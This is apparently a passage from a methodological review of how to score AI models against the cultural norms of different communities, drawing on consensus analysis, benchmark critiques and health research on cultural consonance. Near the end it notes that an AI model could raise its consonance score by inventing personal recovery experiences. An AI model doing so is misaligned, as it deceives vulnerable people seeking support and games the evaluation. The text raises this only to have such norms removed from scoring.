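Many evaluations of AI models handle cultural differences by sorting people into countries. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an anthropological review of 20 cultural benchmarks, criticises several of them for treating each country's culture as uniform. One benchmark, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another, LLM-GLOBE, treats the Arabic language as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

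The reviewers' table of faults covers 21 benchmarks. It marks six for using countries as cultures and six for treating majority votes or other pooled judgments as correct answers. Only CDEval has both faults, so 11 of the 21 have at least one. The benchmarks are hand-picked, and the counts depend on the reviewers' judgment. For instance, NormAd is not marked for using countries as cultures, although it sorts its etiquette norms by country. A stricter reader would probably mark more than six for that fault.

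Grouping people by country can combine people who have two different answer keys, and it can separate people in different countries who share one. Checking for agreement within each country can detect some cases of the first problem. A majority vote detects none of them, because it produces an answer whether 95 per cent of people agree or 51 per cent do. Social Chemistry 101, one of the marked benchmarks, collected explanations that showed people reasoning in different ways, but then used the most common answers for training.

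Countries are still a reasonable place to start, because people who live under the same laws and went through the same school system may well share many norms. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept nationality as one layer among several, and recommend that benchmarks also record where people disagree and let communities say which disagreements matter. For a consonance score, this means treating the idea that people in a country share one answer key as a hypothesis that the interviews could refute.

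### Consensus analysis of AI models in ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor come closest to testing AI models in this way. They asked ten AI models 146 questions from 12 domains of the World Values Survey, wording each question six ways, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They scored the AI models alongside people, and also ran separate consensus analyses on the people's and the AI models' answers and compared the results.

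They made two comparisons. One is the share of questions for which the two answer keys match after rounding. The other is an agreement gap: the share of variance that the first factor explains among the AI models, minus the share that it explains among people. A positive gap means that the AI models agree with one another more than people do. The countries fall into two groups of five according to their ethnic diversity, and three domains illustrate the patterns that the researchers describe:

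| Domain | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Agreement gap, less diverse countries | Agreement gap, more diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religious values, the AI models mostly reached the same answers as people but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the AI models also agreed more than people did, but often on answers that differed from people's, so their consensus was artificial. On happiness and well-being, people in the less diverse countries agreed strongly, but the AI models did not form a matching consensus.

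The agreement is inflated, partly because of the method. An AI model that has learned a country's typical answer will give it every time, while survey respondents give their own answers, which vary. The 60 sets of answers also include six from each AI model, and these are not independent. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each wording separately, they found that the domain and the type of country mattered more than the wording, which makes it less likely that the repeated answers explain all of the inflated agreement.

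The low match on science and technology may partly reflect the answer scale. People answered these questions on a ten-point scale, and the comparison counts a 7 against an 8 as a complete mismatch. The corruption questions have only four options, so the two keys could match much more easily by chance. The number of options cannot explain the poor match on well-being, whose questions also have four.

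If ethnic diversity made a single answer key less suitable, results for the two groups of countries should differ. But after correcting for the number of tests, Pothugunta and Lalor found a significant difference in the agreement gap for only one domain, happiness and well-being, and none in the share of matching answers.

Even this one difference probably has little to do with norms. The sample questions for the domain are about hardship, such as going without food. The less diverse countries are Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and the more diverse are Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States. If hardship is rarer or more evenly spread in the first group, people there will give more similar answers, whether or not they share a cultural model of well-being.

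The lack of other differences is weak evidence that one answer key is enough. With five countries in each group, the study could detect only very large differences. On security, the keys matched for 77 per cent of questions in the more diverse countries and 37 per cent in the less diverse ones, and even this gap was not significant after correction.

### Two problems with the country test

Pothugunta and Lalor classified countries by ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. It ranges from 0.011 for Japan to 0.657 for Peru. But people from different ethnic groups may share the same norms for a given domain, and people of the same ethnicity may divide by religion, age or politics. It therefore remains unknown whether the more and less ethnically diverse countries in the study differ in their number of answer keys.

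The agreement gap cannot settle this either, because it uses only the first factor. In the example with groups of 60 and 40, that factor would explain about 41 per cent of the total variance, the same share as in a population with one answer key and an average competence of about 0.64. A divided population of well-informed people would therefore look the same as a united population of moderately informed people. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look beyond the first factor, for example at residual agreement within subgroups.

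In standard consensus analysis, each person's loading is the number that relates their answers to the first factor. A negative loading is a warning that those answers run against the shared pattern. Pothugunta and Lalor drop the minus sign by calculating competence from the loading's absolute value, so a respondent who opposes the consensus on nearly everything can receive the same high score as one who supports it.

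Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, analysed how US senators voted on 19 matters of interest to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, in 2005 and 2006. The first factor explained 92 per cent of the variance, 25 times as much as the next. That eigenvalue ratio alone would suggest an overwhelming consensus. But more than half of the senators had negative loadings, because Democrats and Republicans mostly voted against each other.

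Two equal groups whose keys agree on only 20 norms out of 100 produce a ratio of 4.0, the same as two groups whose keys agree on 80. Only the signs distinguish the two cases, so taking absolute values makes a population in which half the people reject most of what the other half expect look the same as one with broad agreement.

It is not clear that this affected the results for AI models. An AI model that reversed the human answers could in principle have scored as highly competent, but the separate comparison of answer keys offers some protection, because reversed answers would seldom match. Another limitation of the scoring is that Pothugunta and Lalor divide each loading by a value near the top of the sample's range, so the most typical respondents score about 1 no matter how weak the consensus is. They warn that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern and should not be read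 as better cultural knowledge.

### Aunger's objection

Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, argues that it is a mistake to identify culture with agreement. On Aunger's view, a belief is cultural if a person learned it from others, however few people hold it. Every new belief starts with one person, so if culture means shared belief, a belief must become cultural at some point as it spreads. Aunger sees no good reason to put that point at 51, 75 or 90 per cent of people.

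Aunger supports this with cases in which social learning did not produce agreement, or agreement arose without it. Ideas about "hot" and "cold" foods and remedies go back to Hippocrates and almost certainly spread from person to person, yet researchers often find too little agreement to call them shared. Americans have no such tradition, but when researchers asked a group of them to classify foods as hot or cold, they agreed with one another as much as members of a group that has one. The Americans seem to have relied on how spicy a food is and whether people serve it warm.

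Aunger also tested how stable an answer key is, using food avoidances reported by 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aunger repeatedly reran the consensus analysis with a different sample or coding, for instance without the youngest people, and the answer keys differed substantially. Random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group varied nearly as much as samples from different groups. Individual competence scores also depended on whose answers the analysis included.

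These tests are harsher than normal practice, as Aunger partly concedes, because some of their methods for choosing samples and recoding answers were irregular. The ten-year comparison in Ribeirão Preto shows that an answer key can be stable, but researchers have to establish this for each domain and population.

The best reply to the wider objection is that a consonance score needs an expectation that people in the community share, not a definition of culture. Without a shared expectation, there is nothing to compare conduct with. Agreement is evidence of such an expectation, wherever it came from. If everyone in an office expects a condolence message within a week, an AI agent that sends it a month late has let them down, whether they learned the norm from their parents or each worked it out alone.

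When people disagree, an evaluator may conclude that they share no single standard for scoring an AI model, but not that they have no culture in that domain. For example, Romney and colleagues found no coherent beliefs in Guatemalan data on hot and cold remedies. Mueller and Veinott reanalysed these data with a method that allows for several answer keys, and found two groups with different but consistent answers. The groups largely agreed about 13 of the 27 diseases. For the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other did the reverse.

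This reanalysis covers only about two dozen informants, so it does not settle the matter. Mueller and Veinott picked out those 14 diseases because the groups disagreed about them, so if one group's answers followed contagion, the other's had to follow the opposite pattern. But the selection did not require any link with contagion, and the link was strong (correlations of 0.79 and −0.85). It is at least plausible that the women had learned two competing rules, and that the standard analysis wrongly indicated no shared tradition when there were two.

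Aunger's objection still holds on one point, the choice of whom to interview. Consensus analysis takes the list of respondents as given, and in the Ituri data, different lists produced different norms and different experts. Aunger concludes that researchers need a reason from outside the analysis to prefer one group to another. In Ribeirão Preto, the researchers based their choice on the city limits and their knowledge of the city's neighbourhoods.

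Knowing who has signed up to use an AI model doesn't establish whose expectations the model ought to meet. For a condolence message, the recipients' norms matter most, and some recipients may never have used the model that wrote it.

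## Scoring an AI model against several communities

After deciding whose expectations count, an evaluator needs to find out how many answer keys those people hold. The evaluator can name likely groups beforehand and run consensus analysis on each, or analyse everyone together and look for agreement that the overall key does not explain. Statistical software can also sort people into groups from their answers alone. The AI model then gets a separate consonance score for each key, and the evaluator must decide how to report them.

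### Naming the groups in advance

The simplest method is to group respondents by a known characteristic, such as region or religion, and analyse each group separately. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* analyses urban and rural residents separately, as well as the full sample. The method needs no special software, and the evaluator knows whom each key describes, which makes it easier to match keys to users later. But it can find only the divisions that someone thought to look for, and it depends on good background data. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* had to drop four participants because their details were too incomplete for testing subgroups.

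Testing many subgroups can produce an apparent consensus by chance. In *What makes partnerships work?*, Mathews and Drake (2026) asked 80 people who had worked on university-nonprofit partnerships to rank 18 reasons why such partnerships succeed. The eigenvalue ratio for the whole sample was 2.96, just below the customary threshold of 3. Six of the 15 overlapping subgroups they then analysed met the threshold, with ratios from 3.00 to 3.60. When the full sample is this close to the threshold, a few subgroups will probably cross it by chance, so these results are weak evidence that any subgroup has its own answer key.

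The sample included only 20 students. Their average competence was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. Such a gap can mean that a group holds a different key or that its members know less about the shared one. The students' own ratio fell short of 3, so they did not clearly share a key among themselves. They placed support from administrators and an influential champion much lower than other respondents did. Students probably have few dealings with administrators, so inexperience explains this at least as well as a different norm.

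An evaluator could save money by having an AI model play members of each community, but agreement among these personas may reflect the model's tendencies rather than anything people in the community share. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested panels of four personas, all played by the same model, for each of 20 countries on 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed the 3:1 test, and the median ratio was above 22 for both AI models tested. Even so, the personas for one country did not agree unanimously on about a third of the dilemmas.

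### Looking for residual agreement

*Residual agreement* is the patterned agreement within subgroups that remains after the analyst subtracts the overall consensus. The analyst multiplies two people's competence scores to predict how much they should agree if they share one answer key, then subtracts this prediction from their actual agreement. If there is only one key, the remainders should look random.

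Comparing each pair's actual agreement with the agreement predicted from their competences can expose a minority that the eigenvalue ratio misses. In the earlier example of 90 and 10 people whose keys agree on 60 of 100 norms, the ratio was 9.5, high enough to suggest a single culture, and members of the minority appeared to have a competence of about 0.18. Two people with that competence should have an agreement of 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03. Two members of the minority actually have an agreement of 0.64, which leaves a residual of 0.61. For all other pairs, the residual is close to zero.

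Residuals can also distinguish people who hold a different answer key from people who know little. Ten respondents who mostly guessed would also have low competence, but they would agree with one another as little as predicted.

Mathews and Drake used James Boster's version of this method. They found a correlation of 0.752 between observed and residual agreement, and took this as a sign that subgroups might be present. The test proves little, because observed agreement is the sum of predicted and residual agreement and so will correlate with the residuals even if they are pure noise. A rough calculation suggests that, with only 18 items to rank and such modest agreement, noise alone could produce a correlation of about 0.8.

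A better test would compare the average residual within groups with the average between them. The evaluator can then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. If nobody knows which groups to compare, the second factor may suggest some. *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition* explains that each person's coefficient on this factor is positive or negative, and can indicate a subgroup that diverges from the overall pattern in one direction or the other.

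Dressler and colleagues found small differences by age, gender and social class in Ribeirão Preto, but these were differences in residual agreement, and the overall consensus held. A single answer key was therefore reasonable, even though it described some groups better than others.

In their later interviews with 64 residents, average competence in the domain of work and education was 0.46 in the two poorer neighbourhoods and 0.64 in the two richer ones. Poorer residents may have known the shared cultural model less well, or they may have held partly different expectations about careers. Competence scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, so it is worth checking the residuals too. In family life, average competence was 0.80 in both pairs of neighbourhoods, so there was no difference to explain.

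Groups can also share part of a key. Mathews and Drake describe research by the anthropologist Dengah on two Pentecostal churches in Brazil, whose members largely agreed on some core elements of a "complete life" but differed over the importance of others. An evaluator who finds this pattern could score an AI model once on the shared core norms and separately for each group on the rest.

### Sorting people by their answers

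A mixture model is a statistical model that simultaneously estimates several answer keys and which key each respondent is using. It can find divisions that nobody anticipated. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, presents a software package for this called CCTpack.

Gürkan and Suchow set out the version for continuous answers, such as a rating on a sliding scale. The model converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1, and then stretches this range with a logit transformation so that it has no upper or lower limit. It assumes that each respondent belongs to exactly one group, and that they answer in the following way:

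- judgement = the group's key value for the item + a random error
- typical size of the error = the item's difficulty ÷ the respondent's competence
- recorded answer = the respondent's scale habit × the judgement + their shift habit

The errors are independent and normally distributed. The last line adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale, since some mark only the extremes and others mark everything a little high. Without this adjustment, the software might wrongly classify people who mark generously as a separate culture.

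Suppose a promise of prayers has a value of 0.82 in one key and 0.18 in another (1.5 and −1.5 on the logit scale), and a respondent with no unusual marking habits rates it at 0.70. If the item's difficulty and the respondent's competence are both 1, this answer is about 13 times as likely under the first key as under the second. If the respondent's competence is only 0.5, errors are twice as large and the ratio falls to about 2. Ten equally informative answers would still raise the odds to more than 500 to 1, so the software can often match even a poorly informed person to a key if the questionnaire covers enough disputed norms.

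In 2023, Gürkan and Suchow added a Dirichlet process, a statistical tool that allows new groups when the data appear to require them, so the number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance. They also added embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent the content of a text or picture. For each group, their model learns to convert an item's embedding into a key value, so it can predict the group's answer to an item that nobody has rated. For example, it might use ratings of "offer practical help" to predict how a group would rate "offer to bring food".

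Predicting norms from embeddings would be convenient for evaluating AI models, since interviews can never cover every norm that might come up. But the embeddings come from neural networks that may carry cultural assumptions of their own, so an evaluator should have community members confirm a predicted norm before penalising an AI model for breaking it.

They tested the method on 40 sets of ratings by predicting items they had left out. The predictions explained an average of 33 per cent of the variance with a single key and 41 per cent with several. The method found at least two groups in every set, and nearly five on average. In 23 of the 40 sets, at least half of the respondents belonged to one group.

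These groups are not necessarily communities with different norms. Thirty-three of the 40 sets contained first impressions of computer-generated faces, and the method found five groups even for judgements of skin and hair colour. People seem unlikely to divide into five cultures over hair colour. For ratings of how funny jokes are, the method found 12 groups but predicted ratings of the omitted jokes no better than with a single key. An evaluator should therefore accept extra keys only if they improve predictions, and should then interview members of each group to check whether they recognise the difference.

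The number of groups also depended heavily on which adjustments the statistical method made. In ratings of how effective 293 people are as leaders, the full method found six or seven groups. When Gürkan and Suchow removed the adjustment for how widely respondents spread their ratings, it found only one group, and when they removed the adjustment for competence, it found ten. The groups did not match the respondents' demographics. This could mean that demographic categories miss real divisions in how people see leadership, or that the groups are partly an artefact.

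A follow-up paper, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus Theory* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024), left out the embeddings and analysed the answers of 2,105 American adults to 62 questions about AI. It found four keys, held by 58, 24, 10 and 8 per cent of respondents. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. The questions asked for people's own opinions, so the four keys describe attitudes rather than expectations about conduct.

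For large samples, Gürkan and Suchow propose a simpler procedure that works with ordinary consensus analysis. It starts with everyone in one group and computes that group's key. Anyone whose competence falls below a chosen threshold starts a new group, and everyone then moves to the group whose key fits them best. This repeats until nobody falls below the threshold. A higher threshold produces more groups, so an evaluator should try several thresholds and report how much the result changes.

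For most evaluations, it seems best to start with named groups and check the residuals in each. A mixture model is useful for checking whether the named groups leave something out, but its output is too sensitive to be the only evidence that a community exists.

### People who belong to several communities

Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that people often follow different norms in different contexts, which their model does not allow. A nurse who grew up in Manila and works in Oslo may expect a promise of prayers from relatives and a short, secular note from colleagues. If the software has to put the nurse in one group, it may treat half of the nurse's knowledge as error.

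The interviews can avoid this problem because the interviewer asks what a community expects, not what the respondent wants. The nurse could rate the items once for relatives and once for colleagues, and the evaluator could analyse the two sets of ratings separately. Knowing two communities well may be common. Of the 80 people Mathews and Drake surveyed, 34 had worked on partnerships in both universities and nonprofit organisations. Their eigenvalue ratio was 3.2, so their mixed experience had not split them into two groups with different views.

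The evaluator should therefore choose the answer key based on the situation rather than the user. If the nurse asks for help with a message to an aunt in Manila, the relatives' key applies, and if the next message is to a colleague in Oslo, the other key applies.

### Three policies for two groups

Suppose that 90 per cent of users belong to one community and 10 per cent to another, and that the two communities' keys agree on 60 of 100 equally important norms. An AI model could follow the majority's key for everyone. It could follow the majority on 20 of the 40 disputed norms and the minority on the other 20. Or it could guess which community each user belongs to and follow that community's key.

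If the AI model guesses correctly with probability *c* in both communities, a correct guess scores 1.0 and a wrong one 0.6, so its expected score is:

1.0 × *c* + 0.6 × (1 − *c*) = 0.6 + 0.4*c*

The table assumes that the AI model carries out each policy perfectly:

| Policy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
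| Split disputed norms evenly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Guess, right 70% of the time | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Guess, right 95% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Guessing beats the even split for both communities when it is right more than half the time (*c* above 0.5). To beat the majority policy's average, it has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time, because treating everyone as a member of the majority is already right for 90 per cent of users.

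A real AI model would probably recognise the two communities with different accuracy. If it correctly recognised 95 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of the minority, it would score 0.98 for the majority and 0.84 for the minority, with an average of 0.966. The average is barely higher than under the majority policy, but the minority's score is much higher.

*CuMA* (2026) argues that an AI model should adapt to the user's group, because conflicting values can be valid at the same time and the best response depends on who is asking. It describes a model that averages over groups as suffering from "mean collapse". The even split in the example has this weakness because it satisfies neither community fully. However, adapting is better only if the model can identify the relevant community often enough.

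Some differences between keys do not force the model to choose between communities. If one community insists on an offer of practical help and the other does not mind either way, a message that includes the offer suits both. The evaluator can usually identify such cases from the importance ratings, and should separate them from norms where following one community means offending the other.

### Averages, worst groups and full tables

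Averaging over users favours the majority policy, which scores 0.96 even though it follows none of the minority's 40 disputed norms. Giving each community equal weight does not solve this, because the majority policy then averages 0.80, the same as the even split, although the two policies treat the minority very differently.

Reporting the score of the worst-served group shows how the minority fares. By this measure, the majority policy scores 0.60 and the even split scores 0.80. But the measure can reward an AI model for serving most people worse. Moving from the majority policy to the even split raises the score by 0.20 for a tenth of users and lowers it by 0.20 for the other nine-tenths.

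Chance can also lower the worst-group score. Suppose an AI model's true score is 0.80 in each of 20 communities, and the evaluator checks 50 independent outputs in each. The lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.69 on average, even though the true scores are all equal. Before concluding that an AI model serves one community badly, the evaluator should retest it in that community with new outputs.

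The safest choice is a full table with a row for each community, giving its score and margin of error, its approximate share of users, how many people contributed to its answer key, and how strongly they agreed. Disputed norms need a separate column because an overall score can look moderately good even when the model fails on all of them. Under the majority policy, for example, the minority's score of 0.60 consists of 60 out of 60 on the shared norms and 0 out of 40 on the disputed ones. Averages and worst-group scores are useful summaries as long as the table accompanies them.

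### Groups without a consensus

If a community's interviews do not reveal a shared key, the evaluator should leave its score blank and report the reason, the eigenvalue ratio and the number of respondents. A score of zero would count disagreement among people as a failure of the AI model, and using a neighbouring community's key would assume an agreement that nobody has found. The evaluator should also exclude the community from the average and the worst-group score, and state what share of users the average covers, because an average of 0.95 means much less if it leaves out half of them.

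People may still agree on a few things. In the study by Mathews and Drake, the same three reasons for success ranked highest in every subgroup: clear goals, regular communication and a shared purpose. The subgroups agreed much less about the reasons in the middle of the list. An evaluator could report how often an AI model follows each norm that nearly everyone in a community supports, without combining the results into a consonance score.

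Evaluators can also test how the AI model handles disagreement within a community. If people there are divided over whether a condolence message should mention religion, the model is wrong to tell a user that everyone expects a mention, whatever message it then writes.

### Inferring norms from a conversation

The policy of guessing depends on how well AI models can work out which norms a user follows. People seldom say, so the model has to infer this from what they write. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

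The ten users from each culture varied in which norms they followed. The researchers took cultural values from published health profiles and randomly decided which ones each user held. A user followed a norm if they held most of the values behind it, avoided it if they rejected most of them, and was otherwise neutral. Each user then had 18 conversations with an AI assistant that revealed their habits, for example by mentioning halal food, without stating where they came from.

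The researchers then gave AI models 52 real health questions for each user, 3,120 cases in all. GPT-5.2 judged the answers against a checklist of how to accommodate the norms that the user followed or avoided. The table gives the percentage of these norms that two of the AI models accommodated:

| What the AI model received | GPT-5.2, followed norms | GPT-5.2, avoided norms | Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed norms | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoided norms |
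|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5 | 47.3 | 2.1 | 38.2 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 45.3 |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 | 52.5 | 10.5 | 46.9 |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |

GPT-5.2 scored 47.3 per cent on avoided norms before it was given any information about the user, because ordinary health advice rarely mentions those norms. The improvement over that baseline was small, but it is more informative than the scores themselves, which Varadarajan and colleagues treat as a measure of resistance to stereotypes.

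The figures for followed norms are low even when the AI model had a list of them, so the checklist may have been too demanding. It includes norms such as a preference for involving family in decisions and a reluctance to ask questions, which may not be relevant to an answer about a rash. A fairer measure compares each AI model's improvement with the improvement it made when given the list. Knowing the norms raised GPT-5.2's score by 18.7 points, while the conversations alone raised it by 3.0, about a sixth as much. With the instruction to look for cues, the score rose by 6.8 points, more than a third as much. The pattern is much the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

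Newer AI models may do better. The results also warrant caution because GPT-5.2 helped write the conversations, wrote the checklists and judged the answers, including its own. Two people also judged 50 of the answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time.

### Naming the community

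An evaluator or developer could avoid the guessing by telling the AI model which community it is dealing with. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested how much this helps AI models imitate 207 communities on Reddit. They collected 9,947 comments that members had written in 2020 in response to 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then wrote a comment on each posted article. The models were given either the article alone, the article and the community's name, or the article, the name, a description of the community and an instruction to reason step by step.

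Naming the community made both AI models better at reproducing its general character, such as how negative its members tend to be, but hardly helped with individual articles. The share of comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) went from 63 to 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 59 to 63 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There was little room for improvement, since even the most popular real comment had the right attitude only 68 per cent of the time. But the models also remained poor at predicting which articles a community would react to more positively. The correlation for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the most popular real comments.

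The effect on tone seemed to vary between communities. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a community's name, its comments matched the members' tone more often in 95 communities and less often in 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79 and 85. Wen and colleagues conclude that naming the community helps some groups and disadvantages others. That may be true, but many of the gains and losses could be due to chance. Each community had only about 11 posts, with one AI comment per post, so one different comment could change a community's result by nine percentage points.

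Imitating a community's members is a different task from helping them politely, so these results do not directly measure consonance. They do suggest that a community's name gives an AI model a general picture of its members but much less idea of what they would want in a particular case.

### The risk of stereotyping users

A general picture of a community is close to a stereotype. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the AI model relied on superficial hints about a community, while real members took a more negative view of the news. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which AI models made assumptions about users' culture based on their names, and fell back on stereotypes even after users had stated their own characteristics.

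The three-policy example makes guessing look too attractive because it treats a wrong guess as no worse than following the wrong key. A person may be more offended if an AI model assumes from their surname that they are religious than if it gives them a generic reply. If a wrong guess lowers the score by an extra 0.2, the expected score becomes 0.4 + 0.6*c*. Guessing then beats the even split only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, and beats the majority policy's average only if it is right more than about 93 per cent of the time.

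To measure stereotyping, an evaluator can include test users from the same culture who follow different norms. For each norm, some users should show that they follow it, some should show that they reject it, and some should give only a weak hint, such as a name. An AI model that applies the norm to all of these users is stereotyping, while one that applies it to none of them is ignoring the norm. The evaluator should report results separately for each kind of user, because an average could hide the differences.

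An AI model can often avoid guessing by asking about the task instead of the user's identity. Someone who wants help with a condolence message may not want to discuss their ethnicity or religion, but will probably not mind being asked whether the family would welcome a mention of prayer. The answer is also a more reliable guide than the family's community, since not everyone in a community wants what most of its members expect.

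## What a high score does and does not show

An evaluator can construct a consonance score correctly without knowing whether a high score benefits anyone. For people, the evidence comes mainly from health research, where scores based on residents' own ratings predicted blood pressure and depression, neither of which was part of those ratings. Nobody has yet shown anything comparable for an AI model.

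### Blood pressure

In the 1991 study, residents of Ribeirão Preto with higher consonance in lifestyle and social support had lower blood pressure. Dressler and colleagues report that this held after they adjusted for age, sex, body mass, socioeconomic status and diet, including salt and alcohol. Adjusting for socioeconomic status matters because a lifestyle score counts possessions and might otherwise measure little more than income.

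Dressler, Balieiro and colleagues (2005), in *Cultural consonance and arterial blood pressure in urban Brazil*, repeated the work in the same city ten years later with more sensitive measures. They found the associations again, in a slightly different pattern, which they attribute to social changes during the decade. They may be right, but chance could also explain the difference. Researchers have found similar associations among African Americans in the rural South, African American adolescents in suburban Chicago, and the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon.

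Blood pressure is an especially useful outcome because it does not depend on self-report. Gloomy answers can create a link between consonance and depression, but they do not change a blood pressure reading. *Culture and the Immune System* likewise used C-reactive protein, a marker of immune activity, as an outcome in 258 Brazilians.

### Depression and the problem of cause

Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos (2017), in *Cultural consonance in life goals and depressive symptoms in urban Brazil*, found fewer depressive symptoms among people with higher consonance. However, depression could also lower consonance, for example by causing people to lose friends or a job.

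Following the same people over time helps to separate the two explanations. In *A prospective study of cultural consonance and depressive symptoms in urban Brazil*, Dressler, Balieiro and colleagues (2007) found that changes in consonance were associated with depressive symptoms two years later, independently of stressful life events. The association was stronger for family life and lifestyle, the domains where residents agreed most. The researchers had predicted this, because falling short of a widely shared expectation should hurt more.

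The 2024 study by Dressler and colleagues covered a longer period. They randomly chose 100 of the 477 people in their 2011 survey and re-interviewed 64 of them, on average four years after the first interview. They then removed from each later score what the earlier scores predicted, and compared the remaining changes. People whose consonance had risen tended to report less distress. In one version of the analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in consonance went with a fall of 0.37 standard deviations in distress.

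The full analysis accounted for 61.7 per cent of the variance in later distress, but distress at the first interview could account for about half of the variance by itself (the two distress scores correlated at 0.707).

Since consonance and distress changed over the same four years, the analysis cannot show which changed first. Dressler and colleagues acknowledge that each may affect the other. Their published correlations allow a rough check that leaves out age, income and the other variables. Among people who started with equal distress, those with higher consonance had less distress four years later (a standardised coefficient of about −0.28). Initial distress only weakly predicted later consonance among people who started with equal consonance (about −0.09). This favours the researchers' explanation that consonance affects distress, but with 64 people the difference between the coefficients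 could be due to chance.

Lasting differences between people can also make an association misleading. In *Cultural consonance and body morphology*, Reyes-García, Gravlee and colleagues (2010) used five annual surveys of 791 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia. People with higher consonance had higher body measurements than others, as expected in a society at an early stage of economic development, but the association disappeared when the researchers compared each person with themselves in other years. It probably came from something fixed about the individuals, such as their upbringing. The psychological findings from Bolivia are more reliable, because changes in consonance went with changes in mood. The blood pressure studies compared different people at one time, so they deserve the same caution as the body measurements.

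### Who benefits, and by which standard

In *Age at Arrival and Depression among Mexican Immigrant Women in Alabama*, Andrews, Oths and Dressler (2022) found that consonance made almost no difference to depressive symptoms among women who had come to the United States young. Among women who had arrived later in life, those with low consonance had many more symptoms than those with high consonance.

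The study also happens to test how much scores depend on which of two answer keys is used. When 41 women ranked 42 ingredients of *la buena vida*, "the good life", the eigenvalue ratio was below 3. The researchers used residual agreement to divide the women into groups of 27 and 14. One group put more weight on education and character, and the other on household goods and technology. Each group then reached a ratio of 3, but this is weak evidence of two cultures, because sorting people by similarity is bound to increase agreement within the groups. Andrews and colleagues scored a further sample of women by both standards, and the scores correlated at 0.997.

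An evaluator of AI models should not expect two keys to give such similar results. Both groups of women wanted the same things and differed only in emphasis, but two communities may want opposite things, as in the example of the promise of prayers.

Outcomes can also reveal that a scale measures something unexpected. In the 2018 study, higher consonance in national identity was associated with more distress (coefficient 0.338), the reverse of the usual result. The scale used only unflattering descriptions of Brazilians, so a high scorer held a cynical view of the country. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a procedure measures what its name implies. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) raises the same question about NormAd's etiquette stories.

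### What would take the place of health

Dressler explains the health findings by arguing that people who fall short of shared goals see themselves as unsuccessful and others treat them with less respect, and that the resulting stress harms their health. This mechanism does not apply to an AI model that writes a rude email. The harm would fall on the people who send or receive it, so the outcomes to measure are whether those people take offence, understand the message, trust the AI model appropriately, keep using it and get good help.

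The outcome must also differ from the norm. If an evaluator asks recipients how appropriate a message was, their answers largely repeat the ratings behind the answer key. Evidence that recipients of consonant messages reply more often, or are more likely to accept an offer of help, would be more convincing.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how closely different AI models follow a community's norms and then shown that people fare better with the more consonant ones.

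*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) comes fairly close to testing whether models with higher scores are more useful to a community. In its experiment, 118 Indian and American participants wrote about cultural practices, alone or with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions increased productivity more for the Americans than for the Indians, who had to put in more effort for similar benefits. Poor cultural fit is a plausible reason, but the study compared two groups of users rather than AI models with different scores, and the groups may also have differed in how they write English.

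In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to people seeking support in five Reddit communities for opioid recovery. They drew the communities' norms from written rules, comments that members voted up or down, and 61 research articles. GPT-4, now a very old model, avoided overloading people with information in 85 per cent of replies and offered reassurance in 60 per cent. But it broke the norm against prescriptive advice in 35 per cent and gave support that did not fit the person's needs in 40 per cent.

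Three of the researchers then looked for risks in the replies and found them both in replies that followed the norms and in replies that broke them. For example, reassurance is normally welcome, but too much of it can leave a distressed person without a reason to act. These were expert judgements, and nobody measured what happened to people who received such replies.

The communities also value members who share their own experience of recovery. An AI model has no such experience, so it can follow this norm only by inventing one, and doing so would raise its consonance score. An evaluator should remove any norm that an AI model cannot honestly follow, or replace it with what the community would expect from an AI model in that situation.

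### Why approval is not enough

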